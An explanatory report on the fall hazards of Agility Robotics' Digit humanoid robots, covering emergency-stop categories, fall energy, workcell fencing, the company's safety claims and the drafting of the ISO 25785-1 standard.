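# Agility Robotics and the safety of humanoid robots around people

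## Why is it dangerous to stand next to a walking robot?

Agility Robotics is an American company that makes Digit, a two-legged robot for moving bins and parts in warehouses and factories. According to Verdict, the company grew out of Oregon State University's Dynamic Robotics Laboratory in 2015. It is based in Salem, Oregon, where its new factory had an eventual goal of 10,000 robots, according to Fortune (2024). Its shares trade on Nasdaq after a merger that closed in November 2026 (secwatch.observer, *Agility Robotics closes SPAC merger at $2.5B equity value*, 2026). Digit 4, the model now in use, is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 65 kg, according to MIT Technology Review (2025). At one plant of the car-parts maker Schaeffler, it repeatedly carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, taking about a minute per trip. Agility unveiled a successor, Digit 5,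 on September 15, 2026, in a press release titled *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*.

Factories have lived with dangerous robots for sixty years. What Digit adds is that it can fall on someone.

A statically stable object, such as a table or a cart, stays upright without power. Its centre of mass, the point at which its weight in effect acts, is directly above the area enclosed by its contact points with the floor. A dynamically stable robot stays upright only by constant powered control. During a stride, a walking biped often has one foot on the ground and its centre of mass beyond the edge of that foot, so it is falling and has to take the next step in time to catch itself. Even when it stands still with its weight over both feet, a biped needs its motors to keep its knees and hips from folding.

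### What happens when the power goes

Suppose a worker sees something wrong and hits the emergency stop (E-stop), the red button that halts a machine, and this triggers a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately.

When a fixed industrial arm loses power, brakes clamp its joints and it stops more or less where it was, with its base still bolted to the floor. A wheeled warehouse robot rolls or brakes to a halt and then rests on its wheels. A red emergency stop button makes sense for these machines only because cutting the power removes most of the danger.

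When a two-legged robot loses torque in its legs, it falls, and how fast depends on the way it falls. If the legs stay straight and the robot tips over like a pole, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ankles, a one-degree lean becomes a full fall in about 1.6 seconds. If the knees give way, the body can drop the same 0.9 metres in a little over 0.4 seconds. Both cases are idealised and a real collapse mixes the two, but either way a bystander has very little time to react. Aaron Prather, a director at the standards body ASTM International, told MIT Technology Review that the usual remedy of pressing a button to cut the current is not available for a humanoid, because the robot will probably fall and the fall may be the greater risk.

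The alternative is a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt and then cuts it. For a biped, this roughly means that the controller finishes or shortens the current step and gets the feet under the body before the motors lose power. Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for Digit in March 2025. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* described the aim as a gentle stop without falling over. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that the robot gets a set amount of time to reach a safe state, and that it might drop whatever it is carrying and get down on all fours before it shuts off.

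A category 1 stop prevents a fall only if it ends in a statically stable posture, so the robot has to get down on all fours before its power is cut. If it stops on two feet and then loses power, it will still fall, but a few seconds later.

A controlled stop also works only if the robot can still carry it out. A seized knee motor, a dead battery, a wet patch under one foot or a fault in the balance software can each take away the control it needs, and once the robot leans past a certain angle, no step will reach far enough to recover. According to Agility Robotics' 2026 essay *Built for the Real World*, an earlier Digit took its safety signals from a controller outside the robot and fell when communication failed. The company later put a safety controller on board and made a lost connection trigger the controlled stop. It still kept every deployed Digit behind barriers, citing "motion and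 stability risks".

A category 1 stop also has a drawback, because the robot keeps moving under power for a second or more after someone tells it to stop. That delay is worthwhile for a person across the aisle but may not be for someone whose hand is already caught under the robot's arm, so no single stop category suits both people.

Digit collapsed at a trade show in March 2025 after seeming to move boxes normally, MIT Technology Review reported. It landed face-first on the concrete and dropped the bin it was carrying. One fall isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and Verdict put Digit's total working time at more than 65,000 hours by 2026. But Digit was doing the same job it does for customers, in front of an audience Agility had every reason to impress. New Equipment Digest's *Digit*, which covers an earlier and lighter model, described a robot durable enough to break its own fall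 with its arms, but a robot that carries bins throughout its shift will often have its arms full when it starts to fall.

A study group of the engineering society IEEE, which Prather led, came to see falling as the main obstacle for humanoid robots. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, call stability the most significant technical and safety barrier to deployment. They compare humanoids with collaborative robots, the slow, force-limited arms that already work beside people. These arms are acceptable because their makers can limit how hard they push if they touch someone. A humanoid can tip over and hurt a person it was not touching, and its makers cannot use software to limit its weight.

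### How much energy is in a fall

The energy available when a robot topples is its mass times the acceleration of gravity times the height of its centre of mass, or E = mgh. The table uses press figures for Digit's masses and an assumed centre of mass at about half its standing height. That height is plausible for a machine with heavy legs and a battery in its torso, but it could be off by ten centimetres or more.

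| Robot | Reported mass | Assumed height of centre of mass | Energy of a fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early Digit | 45 kg | 0.79 m | about 350 joules |
| Digit 4 | 65 kg | 0.9 m | about 570 joules |
| Digit 5 | 129 kg | 0.9 m | about 1,140 joules |

Sources disagree on the mass of Digit 4. The Robot Report gave about 140 pounds (63.5 kg) when Agility launched the design, while the listing site humanoid.guide has 76 kg in its table and 65 kg in the text below it. At 76 kg, the energy would be about 670 joules. Sources agree more closely on Digit 5. The Chinese outlet 智东西, in *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), attributes a mass of 129 kg and a height of 1.81 metres to the company, and Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, gives the same mass in pounds (284).

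A falling Digit 4 lands with the energy of a 20 kg sack of cement dropped from 2.9 metres, and a falling Digit 5 with that of the same sack dropped from 5.8 metres. The energy actually released is about a sixth lower, because a robot lying on the floor still has its centre of mass perhaps 15 cm up. Digit 5 can also carry 22.7 kg of cargo, and a full load held at waist height adds another 200 joules.

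The harm a falling robot does depends not only on its energy but also on which part of it lands on which part of the person, how hard the surfaces are, and whether the person can get out from underneath. The typical humanoid does badly on all of these counts. Prather and Keller note that nearly all current models have shells of metal alloy, carbon fibre or hard plastic, and that a machine of 60 kg or more may trap whatever it lands on. They give the average humanoid's mass as 66 kg, about half that of Digit 5. When a rigid 1.8-metre body tips over from its feet, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 26 km/h, whatever the body weighs. An impact much weaker than a full fall can also injure someone. Velagapudi gave the example of a blow to the throat, which could cause serious injury with a fraction of the force needed to carry a 15 kg load.

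### Brooks's argument

Rodney Brooks argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that a falling robot is more dangerous than a falling dead weight, because its motors have been adding energy until the moment it falls. Brooks ran a humanoid robotics group at MIT and later founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of robots to factories. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

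Brooks writes that today's humanoids walk on a different principle from people. Human legs are springy. Their tendons, especially the Achilles tendon, store energy on one step and return it on the next, and a purely mechanical walker with no motor can walk down a gentle slope. Today's humanoids have stiff structures and powerful electric motors, and most of them balance using some version of the zero-moment point method, which is more than fifty years old. The zero-moment point is the point on the ground where the floor's push on the robot can be treated as acting. The foot stays flat while this point is inside the sole, but the robot starts to tip if the point reaches the edge. Sensors in the feet track the forces, and the motors throw the limbs and body around to bring the point back. Brooks thinks that companies have added reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to this method,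 which makes falls rarer.

When such a robot stumbles, its motors put a large amount of energy into the legs within a fraction of a second. If the recovery works, the feet push against the ground and remove that energy over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the feet have no ground to push against, and the energy stays in the legs, which swing fast through the air and hit anyone in the way. On this account, the figures in the table leave out part of the hazard because they cover only weight and height. The robot carries the most extra energy just after its strongest attempt to avoid a fall.

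Brooks gives no measurements of leg speed or energy in an actual fall, so the size of this effect is unknown. A controller could instead use the last moments to brake the limbs or fold the body. But the mechanism is physically sound. In the comments under the essay, Brooks recalls being much too close to a Digit when it fell a few years earlier, and says he has not dared go near a walking one since.

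The many people who have felt safe standing beside a half-size humanoid may underestimate the danger of a full-size one. Brooks explains that if every length doubles, mass increases by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the robot needs eight times the energy.

Brooks's factor of eight for a robot of twice the size is too low for a fall. He derives it from F = ma, which shows that a robot with eight times the mass needs eight times the force for the same acceleration. But energy is force times distance, and the distances double too. In E = mgh, the mass is multiplied by 8 and the height by 2, so the energy of toppling is multiplied by 16. In general, this energy grows with the fourth power of length, so a robot 50% taller has about five times the energy, where Brooks's rule gives 3.4. His factor of eight does hold for limbs that move at the same speed in both robots, since kinetic energy at a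 fixed speed depends only on mass. The correction strengthens his case, and he adds that the increase could be larger still, because a leg's strength grows only with its cross-section, so big robots need disproportionately thick legs.

Digit followed the rule until Digit 5. The early model was 1.58 metres tall and weighed 45 kg. Scaled up in proportion to 1.8 metres, it would weigh about 67 kg, which is close to the figure for Digit 4. Digit 5 is hardly any taller than Digit 4 but weighs twice as much. The extra mass doubled the energy of a fall without changing the robot's size enough for a passer-by to notice.

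Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. He does not derive the number, but a rough estimate gives something similar. A 1.8-metre robot that topples flat covers 1.8 metres of floor, outstretched arms add a few tens of centimetres, and a stumbling step or a flying bin could account for much of the rest. He observes that robot companies seem to follow the rule too, since their videos rarely show a person close to a walking humanoid without a large table in between. He predicts that nobody will certify humanoids to share a zone with people until someone designs a two-legged walker that is much safer to be near, and even to touch. He writes in the comments that wheeled robots already find safety approval hard to get, even though they do not fall on people when the power fails.

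One reply in that thread comes from a commenter who writes as "we" and knows Digit's design history in detail. The blog comment is not signed with a company's name, so it should not count as a commitment by Agility. The commenter first explains that older Digits and their predecessors had physical springs made of fibreglass, while newer ones get their springiness from the way the motors are controlled. This weakens Brooks's picture of a uniformly stiff machine, but it does little to address a power failure, because the motors can't produce that springiness without power.

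The commenter says humanoids pose no special regulatory problem for now, because keeping robots in a workcell, a marked-off area that people stay out of while the robot works, is accepted practice throughout robotics. The commenter adds that work to extend the standards to humanoids is under way, and that 24 months is a conservative estimate for a "collaboratively safe" robot that can leave the workcell in an industrial setting. Brooks answered that "all future timelines are conservative until they are not" and advised against expecting such a robot that soon.

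The first claim is right, and Brooks's prediction does not contradict it, since he was writing about shared zones. Brooks and the commenter disagree about the 24-month estimate. Counted from the date of the essay, the 24 months end in September 2027. Koetsier reports that early access to Digit 5 is planned for the middle of that year and a wider release for the end of it. Agility uses "collaborative safety" to mean that a person and a robot may handle the same object at the same time. For Digit 5 it has announced only "cooperative safety", in which the two share a space without barriers but stay a safe distance apart and do not touch. If Digit 5 arrives on schedule, it would meet the commenter's date, but only for cooperative safety, which is the easier goal.

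Cooperative safety could also make Brooks's prediction wrong even if his physics is right, by letting people come near robots without the change in legs that he assumes is necessary. A robot with the same dangerous legs could injure almost no one if it noticed each approaching person in time and got down on the floor before they came within reach of a fall. It would be harder to protect someone who is already two metres away when the robot's foot slips.

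## What has Agility said about keeping people away from Digit, and what has it done?

So far Agility has dealt with this problem by putting barriers around every Digit it deploys.

Agility has said that its deployed Digits work behind fences, and in 2025 its executives said that no humanoid was yet safe enough to work without them. The company does not appear to have said that the fences must stay until the robot meets a published standard, and its plans suggest that it does not think they must.

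### "Zero" cooperatively safe humanoids

Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, made the bluntest statement at the Automate trade show in May 2025, when she said there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoid robots, Tech Briefs (2025) reported. She added that "we are silent with regards to safety" and complained that humanoids lacked even a big red stop button. By "we" she must have meant the industry, since Agility had announced an emergency stop on Digit's body two months earlier.

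Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, gave an example of cooperative safety in an interview for McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*. If she is walking down an aisle and a humanoid comes toward her, it has to recognise that she is a person and not a stone pillar, and then power off parts of itself so that it cannot endanger her.

Collaborative safety would apply if the same robot handed her a tote and both held it for a moment. Distance would no longer protect her, so the robot would have to control how hard it pulls and when it lets go. In Agility Robotics' *Humanoid Robots*, Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder and the company's chief robot officer, writes that a balancing robot cannot simply limit its force as a bolted-down collaborative arm does, because it may need to push hard and suddenly to stay on its feet.

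Even cooperative safety is harder for Digit than for a wheeled warehouse robot. Wise pointed out that wheeled robots stay safe by avoiding everything and stopping when a person gets too close. A humanoid has to touch things to do its job, so it must reach for a tote while keeping clear of the worker beside it.

Agility has not always distinguished between "collaborative" and "cooperative" safety. Its March 2025 press release had a heading about advancing "collaborative safety" and quoted Wise on "cooperative safety", but the features it announced achieved neither.

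Johnson's claim in 2025 was slightly different from Wise's. At Mobile World Congress in March she said that no humanoid robots were "certified to operate outside of a protected area", and blamed both the technology and the regulators, according to ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* (2025). Saying that robots are uncertified is a weaker claim than saying they are unsafe, because a robot could be safe before anyone had certified it. Johnson seems to have thought that Agility was close to having such a robot. "Agility has solved for that," she said in the same talk, and promised a demonstration outside the workcell later that year.

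Two months later, Wise still said that no humanoid was ready. This is consistent with Agility's March statement if the company had solved the problem in a design but not yet in a working robot. In a later interview, summarised in OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*, Johnson said that the company had "the first prototype together in our labs". Wise's judgement therefore applied to Agility's own robots too, though the company now makes an exception for Digit 5.

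### Does the fence have to wait for a standard?

In the summer of 2025, the international standard for robots like Digit, ISO 25785-1, was three to four years from completion. Wise said this timetable did not constrain Agility's work on getting Digit out of its work zone, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). After an interview with Velagapudi, Van der Hoeven reported in *Humanoids Beyond the Hype* that Agility planned to release a robot that could share a workspace without physical separation by the end of 2026. That was about two years before the standard was due, so Agility evidently did not feel bound to wait for it.

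Agility comes closest to the stricter rule when it writes about homes. In *The Realistic Pathway to Home*, the company calls a set of standards for judging robots "essential – not just the opinion of a private company". It does not extend this demand to factories, though factory workers have as much reason as people at home to want more than the maker's opinion.

For workplaces, Hurst proposes outside validation. He writes that a robot cannot be sold at scale until it is demonstrably safe around people, and that proving this takes hazard and risk assessments validated by a third party such as TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation. He expects industry regulations to follow eventually, so a fence could be removed on the basis of an assessor's judgement before the standard exists. The weakness is that the assessor would have no agreed limit for falls to test against, and would have to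 decide whether Agility's own risk analysis was good enough.

Hurst also has a commercial reason for wanting a standard. In Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*, he says that insurers need to understand the risk they are underwriting, and that a standard the whole industry agrees on is the best way to help them do so. A standard would therefore help sell robots, but this does not commit Agility to waiting for one.

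### From a remote button to a safety controller

By the third generation of Digit, the robot's only functional safety device was a remote emergency stop. It worked only if someone was watching, had the button within reach and pressed it in time. Agility next added an external controller meant to reduce the danger, but the robot could now also fall if the controller lost its connection.

In March 2025 Agility Robotics announced that the fourth generation of Digit would have safety functions on board. The announcement covered an onboard safety controller (safety PLC), a category 1 stop, an emergency stop (E-stop) on the robot, a wireless pendant and a fail-safe communication protocol. The safety PLC can stop the robot if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. The pendant is a handheld control with its own E-stop, which lets the customer's staff intervene from a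 distance.

The communication protocol deals with the kind of fault that toppled the earlier robot. Digit's components exchange data over an industrial network called EtherCAT, and the protocol, FailSafe over EtherCAT, adds checks to the safety messages. A device that receives a corrupted message, or no message in time, enters its safe state without waiting for an instruction.

Agility says the safety PLC's functions are rated at performance level d under ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems. At this level, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The next level up, e, requires less than one per ten million hours. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to work, which can hurt someone only if they need it before the fault is found.

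One robot running day and night would take 114 years to reach a million hours, but 150 robots each working 20 hours a day would accumulate about 1.1 million hours in a year. At the limit of level d, that fleet could have roughly one dangerous failure of a given safety function every year. Digit's 65,000 hours of work are far too few to check such a rate, because even a system right at the limit would be expected to produce only 0.065 failures in that time. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from component data and from how well the circuits detect their own faults. In its announcement, Agility described level d as what safety PLCs provide on robots, and did not name an outside body that had assessed Digit's.

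After these additions, Agility Robotics still judged the system "not enough to guarantee the safety of people" around Digit. The hardware list helps to explain why, since every item stops the robot only after someone or something has detected trouble, and none detects people. Level d makes a stop command very likely to take effect, but somebody still has to give it.

A reliable stop command also does not keep a robot upright if it has already slipped. Hurst writes that dynamically stable robots will fall and must be designed so that their falls do not cause injury. Velagapudi told van der Hoeven that Agility wanted to reduce the risk as people approach, "rather than react when they cross a threshold", which was all the fourth-generation system could do.

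### Inside a workcell

At Schaeffler's plant in South Carolina, Digit works behind a plexiglass barrier because it has no equipment for detecting people nearby, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. Hurst says such barriers are there because the robot might fall. Both reasons apply, because Digit could walk into a person it hadn't detected, and it could fall on someone even if it had detected them.

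The workcell also makes detection much easier, because the safety system only has to register that someone has crossed a boundary, rather than recognise a person among shelves, carts and pillars. Van der Hoeven reports that the system powers the robot down if a person enters. The boundary also gives the robot time to respond, provided that it can reach a safe posture before the person reaches it.

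A low fence gives less protection against falls. Johnson described workcell barriers as about waist-high, and Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, has described walls of 10 by 20, presumably in feet. Suppose the barrier is one metre high and a 1.8-metre robot tips toward it like a pole. If the robot's feet are within 1.5 metres of the barrier, its upper body will hit the top or go over it. A cell ten feet wide is about 3 metres across, so almost every spot inside it is that close to one of the long sides. To protect people outside, the panels would have to hold the weight of a falling robot, or people would have to keep back from them. Neither Johnson nor Diez said how strong the panels are or whether people have to keep back.

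Goods can cross the boundary that keeps people away from Digit. *Here's what it could cost to hire a Digit humanoid* (Crowe, 2024) reported that Digit takes totes from wheeled robots and puts them on conveyors at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, that handles the clothing brand Spanx. Agility showed a similar arrangement at Automate in 2025. Digit found its position from QR codes and moved 66 totes an hour, and Agility's cloud software signalled to a wheeled robot when to start its part of the job. Wise said Digit was good for tasks where things come down a line and need to go somewhere else in the same work zone.

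### What the field approval covers

The fenced Digits have passed one outside check that Agility advertises heavily. Agility Robotics announced in *Beyond the Hype* that Digit had passed a field inspection at an ecommerce customer's fulfilment site. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* dates this to November 2025. Agility did not name the customer or the laboratory involved, but described the laboratory as "OSHA-recognized". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, recognises private laboratories that are competent to test and certify products against agreed standards, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

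According to Agility, such inspections look for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards on site. They also help the customer meet OSHA's General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. The result is useful evidence because someone outside Agility examined a working installation and passed it.

But the result applies only to that installation. Agility calls these evaluations "site-specific", and the inspector considers the equipment together with its location, according to *Safety Meets Customization* (2025), a guide from the testing company SGS. Since every Digit in the field worked behind barriers, the inspector almost certainly examined a fenced robot. A customer can learn very little from that result about how Digit would behave among people in an open aisle.

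The term "OSHA-recognized" is also misleading. OSHA recognises laboratories for product testing and certification, and SGS notes that this recognition does not extend to field evaluations. Laboratories need separate accreditation for those, typically under a standard for evaluating unlabelled electrical equipment. OSHA did not approve Digit, and a field inspection does not certify the model.

In its marketing, Agility calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset" (*Beyond the Hype*) and offers customers "safe, certified fleets" (*While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work*, 2025). One site inspection supports neither phrase. Agility also lists standards it built Digit to meet, including ISO 10218 for industrial robots. But Wise had said in May 2025 that existing standards do not cover the safety of humanoids, so a Digit could meet all of them and still leave the danger of a fall unaddressed.

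### What fences cost, and who gains from saying so

Diez argued against fences on commercial grounds when Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. "You cannot put 150 robots into a warehouse," he said in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), if each one has to be "surrounded by a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those dimensions are in feet, 150 cells would take up 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres), which is only 3% of a million-square-foot distribution centre.

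The larger drawback is probably that a fenced robot can work only inside its fence. Johnson said that customers wanted to send a Digit to the loading dock to fetch a box and bring it back to a workstation, which a robot in a cell cannot do. A fenced robot also stands idle whenever its station has no work, while a person would go and help elsewhere. Johnson told Nikkei Asia that "the real market" was outside the workcell, according to OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*.

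Agility needs that market. Claims Journal reports that the company had revenue of about $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, and that it has about $300 million in multiyear orders. Agility benefits if customers believe that fences are a serious obstacle and that its new robot makes them unnecessary. Diez may be right about the cost, but an estimate from a customer who has paid for the plexiglass would be stronger evidence.

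Agility also stands to gain from criticizing its competitors. It writes in *Built for the Real World* that when robots bump into or strike people in public demonstrations, the only possible conclusion is that their makers "have not prioritized their safety architectures". In *The Realistic Pathway to Home*, it calls a humanoid that walks through a crowd under hidden remote control "a deceptively disguised trick". Hurst told Ars Technica for *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that many startups raise money by "prey[ing] on" the false impressions such performances create. Wise had earlier singled out Tesla's Optimus as a robot without an easy stop, according to Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace*.

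These companies compete with Agility for investors. By July 2024, one of them, Figure, had raised $675 million, while Agility's last completed round had brought in $150 million. If the public came to see unfenced demonstrations as reckless, Agility's slower approach of working in fenced factories first would look like an advantage.

The criticism still has some basis. A humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China, and another danced out of control in a restaurant, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, which summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Manufacturers told the Journal they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid. Agility also gives demonstrations. At Automate it kept Digit in a confined area of its booth, but two months earlier in Barcelona, Johnson used an iPad on stage to tell a Digit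 to put a yellow sponge in a bin, and ITPro does not mention a barrier.

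## What will the new safety standard require, and what is Agility's part in it?

Digit has arms like an industrial robot's and travels like a warehouse vehicle. Factory safety standards cover both kinds of machine, but not a robot that falls over when its power fails.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) last revised in February 2025. The British trade association MTA says in *ISO/NP 25785-1*, its notice of the proposal for a new standard, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, but it excludes machines that have to balance. ISO 13482 covers service robots and does not apply in factories or warehouses.

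The American standard for industrial mobile robots, ANSI/A3 R15.08, comes closest to covering walking humanoids. It applies to ground robots that can plan their own route and change it when something is in the way, according to IFR's *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*. Prather and Keller place walking humanoids in its class for mobile robots with arms. But the classes depend only on physical structure, so Digit is in the same class as a wheeled cart with an arm on top, even though the cart stays upright without power and Digit does not. The standard's committee seems to have seen that stability needed more work, since Robotics & Automation News (2023) reported that it would consider technical reports on new topics, including additional stability tests. According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, the 2026 edition of the standard's first part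 still has the technical content of 2020, which predates Digit's deployment at Amazon by three years.

Combining the rules for arms from one of these standards with the rules for vehicles from another does not work. As Wise pointed out, wheeled robots stay safe by avoiding contact, and a Digit that did the same would stop at every shelf. She told her audience at Automate that the industry had to solve seven problems before humanoids could leave the workcell. The list in Tech Briefs includes detecting people, controlling the load the robot carries, and making its arms and hands safe.

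### What ISO 25785-1 covers

ISO 25785-1, the draft meant to fill the gap, is a Type C standard, so it applies to one kind of machine. It covers robots with what ISO calls "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels and arms. The draft deals with all significant hazards when people use the robot as intended or misuse it in ways the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

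The title avoids the word "humanoid" because it has no agreed definition. Wise asked in Automation World whether a humanoid needs legs and two arms, and whether it can have wheels. Prather and Keller found that requiring any particular feature would exclude robots that people call humanoid, but accepting any human-like feature would make the category too broad to use.

A definition based on balance also fits the hazard better. A four-legged robot can collapse when its power fails, so the draft covers it. A humanoid torso on a broad wheeled base stays upright, so it probably belongs under ISO 26058-1, a separate draft that covers ordinary industrial mobile robots but not balancing ones.

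The draft does not cover robots that people ride or wear, or robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, such as a humanoid steered entirely by remote control. It also excludes the hazards of freezers, explosive atmospheres and dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. A company running a frozen-food warehouse would have to assess the effects of the cold separately.

The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A shop's stockroom might qualify, but the sales floor would not. A robot that meets the standard may therefore still be unsafe around shoppers or children. With its present scope, ISO 25785-1 will not govern a robot that folds laundry at home, although an article on Stacker predicted that the standards governing Digit in an Amazon warehouse would eventually do so.

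For those places, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, whose revised version covers service robots in personal and commercial settings (ISO, 2024). The revised version addresses hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). In that article, the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee calls these omissions a problem.

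ISO 25785-1 covers only the robot, so it will not settle whether a site can take down its fence, even inside a warehouse. ISO intends to develop a separate Part 2 on integrating the robot into an application. ISO 10218 is divided the same way. According to ISO (2025), its first part treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since the danger of an arm also depends on the tool fitted to it and where it stands.

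For Digit, the missing information includes aisle width, floor condition, the load, and how suddenly people can appear. A Digit that met every clause of Part 1 could still need a fence at a site where workers step out from behind shelving two metres away. In June 2026, ISO's list of robotics committee projects did not include Part 2.

### What it may require of a robot that can fall

Outsiders know the title and scope of ISO 25785-1 but not its requirements, because it is a committee draft, which ISO circulates for study within the technical committee. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting group, Working Group 12, gives one clue in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). It writes that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them, because detailed technical rules could hold back advances in AI-driven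 control.

Such an outcome is hard to choose for falls. The group could limit how hard a robot may hit someone, and ISO has begun a separate document, ISO 15066-1, on biomechanical thresholds for contact with robots. But a toppling Digit 5 can release about 1,000 joules, and a blow from it would almost certainly exceed any limit strict enough to protect people. The standard will more likely have to limit how often robots fall, or require that people be out of reach when a robot falls.

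A limit on how often robots fall would be difficult to verify. Suppose Digit had worked its 65,000 hours without a single fall, which Agility has not claimed. By a common statistical rule, zero falls in N hours would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 3/N, or here about one fall per 22,000 hours. A fleet of 150 robots working 20 hours a day could have 50 falls a year and still be under that rate. Manufacturers would need far more operating hours, or tests designed to make robots fall.

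### How far the draft has got

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| April 2025 | UK comment period on the proposal ends |
| June 2025 | Comment period on the working draft closes |
| May 2026 | ISO registers the committee draft |
| June 2026 | Committee consultation under way (stage 30.20) |
| Still to come | Vote on the draft international standard |
| Still to come | Vote on the final draft, then publication |

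The June 2025 date comes from ISO (2025). ISO's monthly bulletin (ISO, 2026) lists the registration and explains the votes. Each of the two remaining votes needs approval from at least 75% of the national member bodies that take part. Novanta says development started in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in mid-2028.

That date could easily slip. ISO's vote on the draft revision of ISO 13482 closed in November 2024, and publication was planned for March 2026, but the final vote had still not begun in June 2026. With the same gap between votes, the first vote on ISO 25785-1 would have to close by the end of 2026 for the final one to start in mid-2028. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start leaving their cages within 18 months and writes that the standards are nowhere near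 ready.

Automation World misprinted the draft's number as 25875, which is one digit away from ISO 25874, a different draft on safety requirements common to industrial and service robots.

### Agility's part in the drafting

Agility proposed the standard, according to Automation World. Tech Briefs names Kevin Reese of Agility as project leader. It also lists him as one of the leaders of the US delegation, along with Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, and Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group.

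Agility Robotics says it contributes to and leads projects in Working Group 12 and the American R15.08 committee. The American committee is preparing a technical report, TR R15.108, on the same kind of robot. Technical reports normally give guidance, so a company could use this one to support its risk assessment but not as a substitute for the standard.

Agility also contributes to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the use of AI in safety functions. The specification matters more for robots that work without a fence, because they have to recognise people, and Agility plans to use AI for that. Engineers can estimate how often a relay or processor will fail, but a neural network can miss someone crouching behind a cart even when every component is working properly.

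Agility wants the specification to address two principles. The first is that AI safety performance should be quantifiable, which includes detecting the AI's failures, finding their causes and managing the risk that remains. If 150 robots each met 200 people a day, they would have about 11 million encounters a year, and a detector that missed one person in a million would miss about 11 people. A company would need an enormous set of test cases that resembled the real site to show that a detector is that good.

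The second principle is that companies should monitor systems after deployment, because conditions change and a model's performance can drift. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells data services for AI, similarly says in Koetsier's article that robots need to learn continuously from failures and unexpected situations. He says humanoids are about ten years behind self-driving cars in the data systems this requires. Monitoring is necessary, but it cannot replace good evidence before the fence comes down, because a person may already have been in danger by the time monitoring reveals a missed detection.

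### Should manufacturers write the rules?

Two of the three leaders of the US delegation work for companies that will sell robots under the standard, and the third works for their trade association. Agility is also building a certification scheme for insurers, according to Stacker. Agility would then have proposed the standard, led its drafting and helped design a scheme that insurers use to judge robots. Novanta lists early knowledge of "emerging market expectations and regulatory direction" among the benefits of taking part.

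Agility Robotics replies that a consensus standard is better than each company following its own best practices, because it draws on experience from across the industry. This is a good argument when it comes to technical knowledge. Agility learned from its own robots that an external safety controller could make them fall, which an outsider might not have thought of. Competitors can also restrain one another, since Boston Dynamics has no reason to accept a requirement that only Agility's Digit can meet. But all of them benefit from limits that their existing robots can pass, and competition does little to prevent such limits.

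The wider process offers some protection. Werner reports in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* that 40 to 50 international experts attended a working group meeting in Barcelona, and the national bodies vote on the result.

Ireland shows how much this can depend on who has time to take part. The *Annual Report 2025* of NSAI, the national standards body, lists 27 member organisations on Ireland's robotics committee, including the state's Health and Safety Authority and eight universities, but no trade union. In 2025 the committee voted in 17 of 28 international ballots. It sent one person to two of the four meetings of ISO's industrial robot safety group and nobody to the other two. Ireland is small and other countries may do more, but the companies with the most at stake are the most likely to attend every meeting.

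The worry about manufacturers will look much stronger if, once the requirements are public, every humanoid already on sale meets the ones on falls, because no current manufacturer would have to change its robot.

### What the IEEE study group recommended

The IEEE study group's September 2025 report makes recommendations on classification, stability and human-robot interaction, but it is not a standard. Prather and Keller recommend classifying all robots by what they can do, without a special category for humanoids. In one of their example scales, a level 1 robot settles into a stable pose when someone turns it off, a level 2 robot needs active control to balance, and a level 3 robot can also step or jump to change its support. ISO 25785-1 would apply to robots at level 2 and above.

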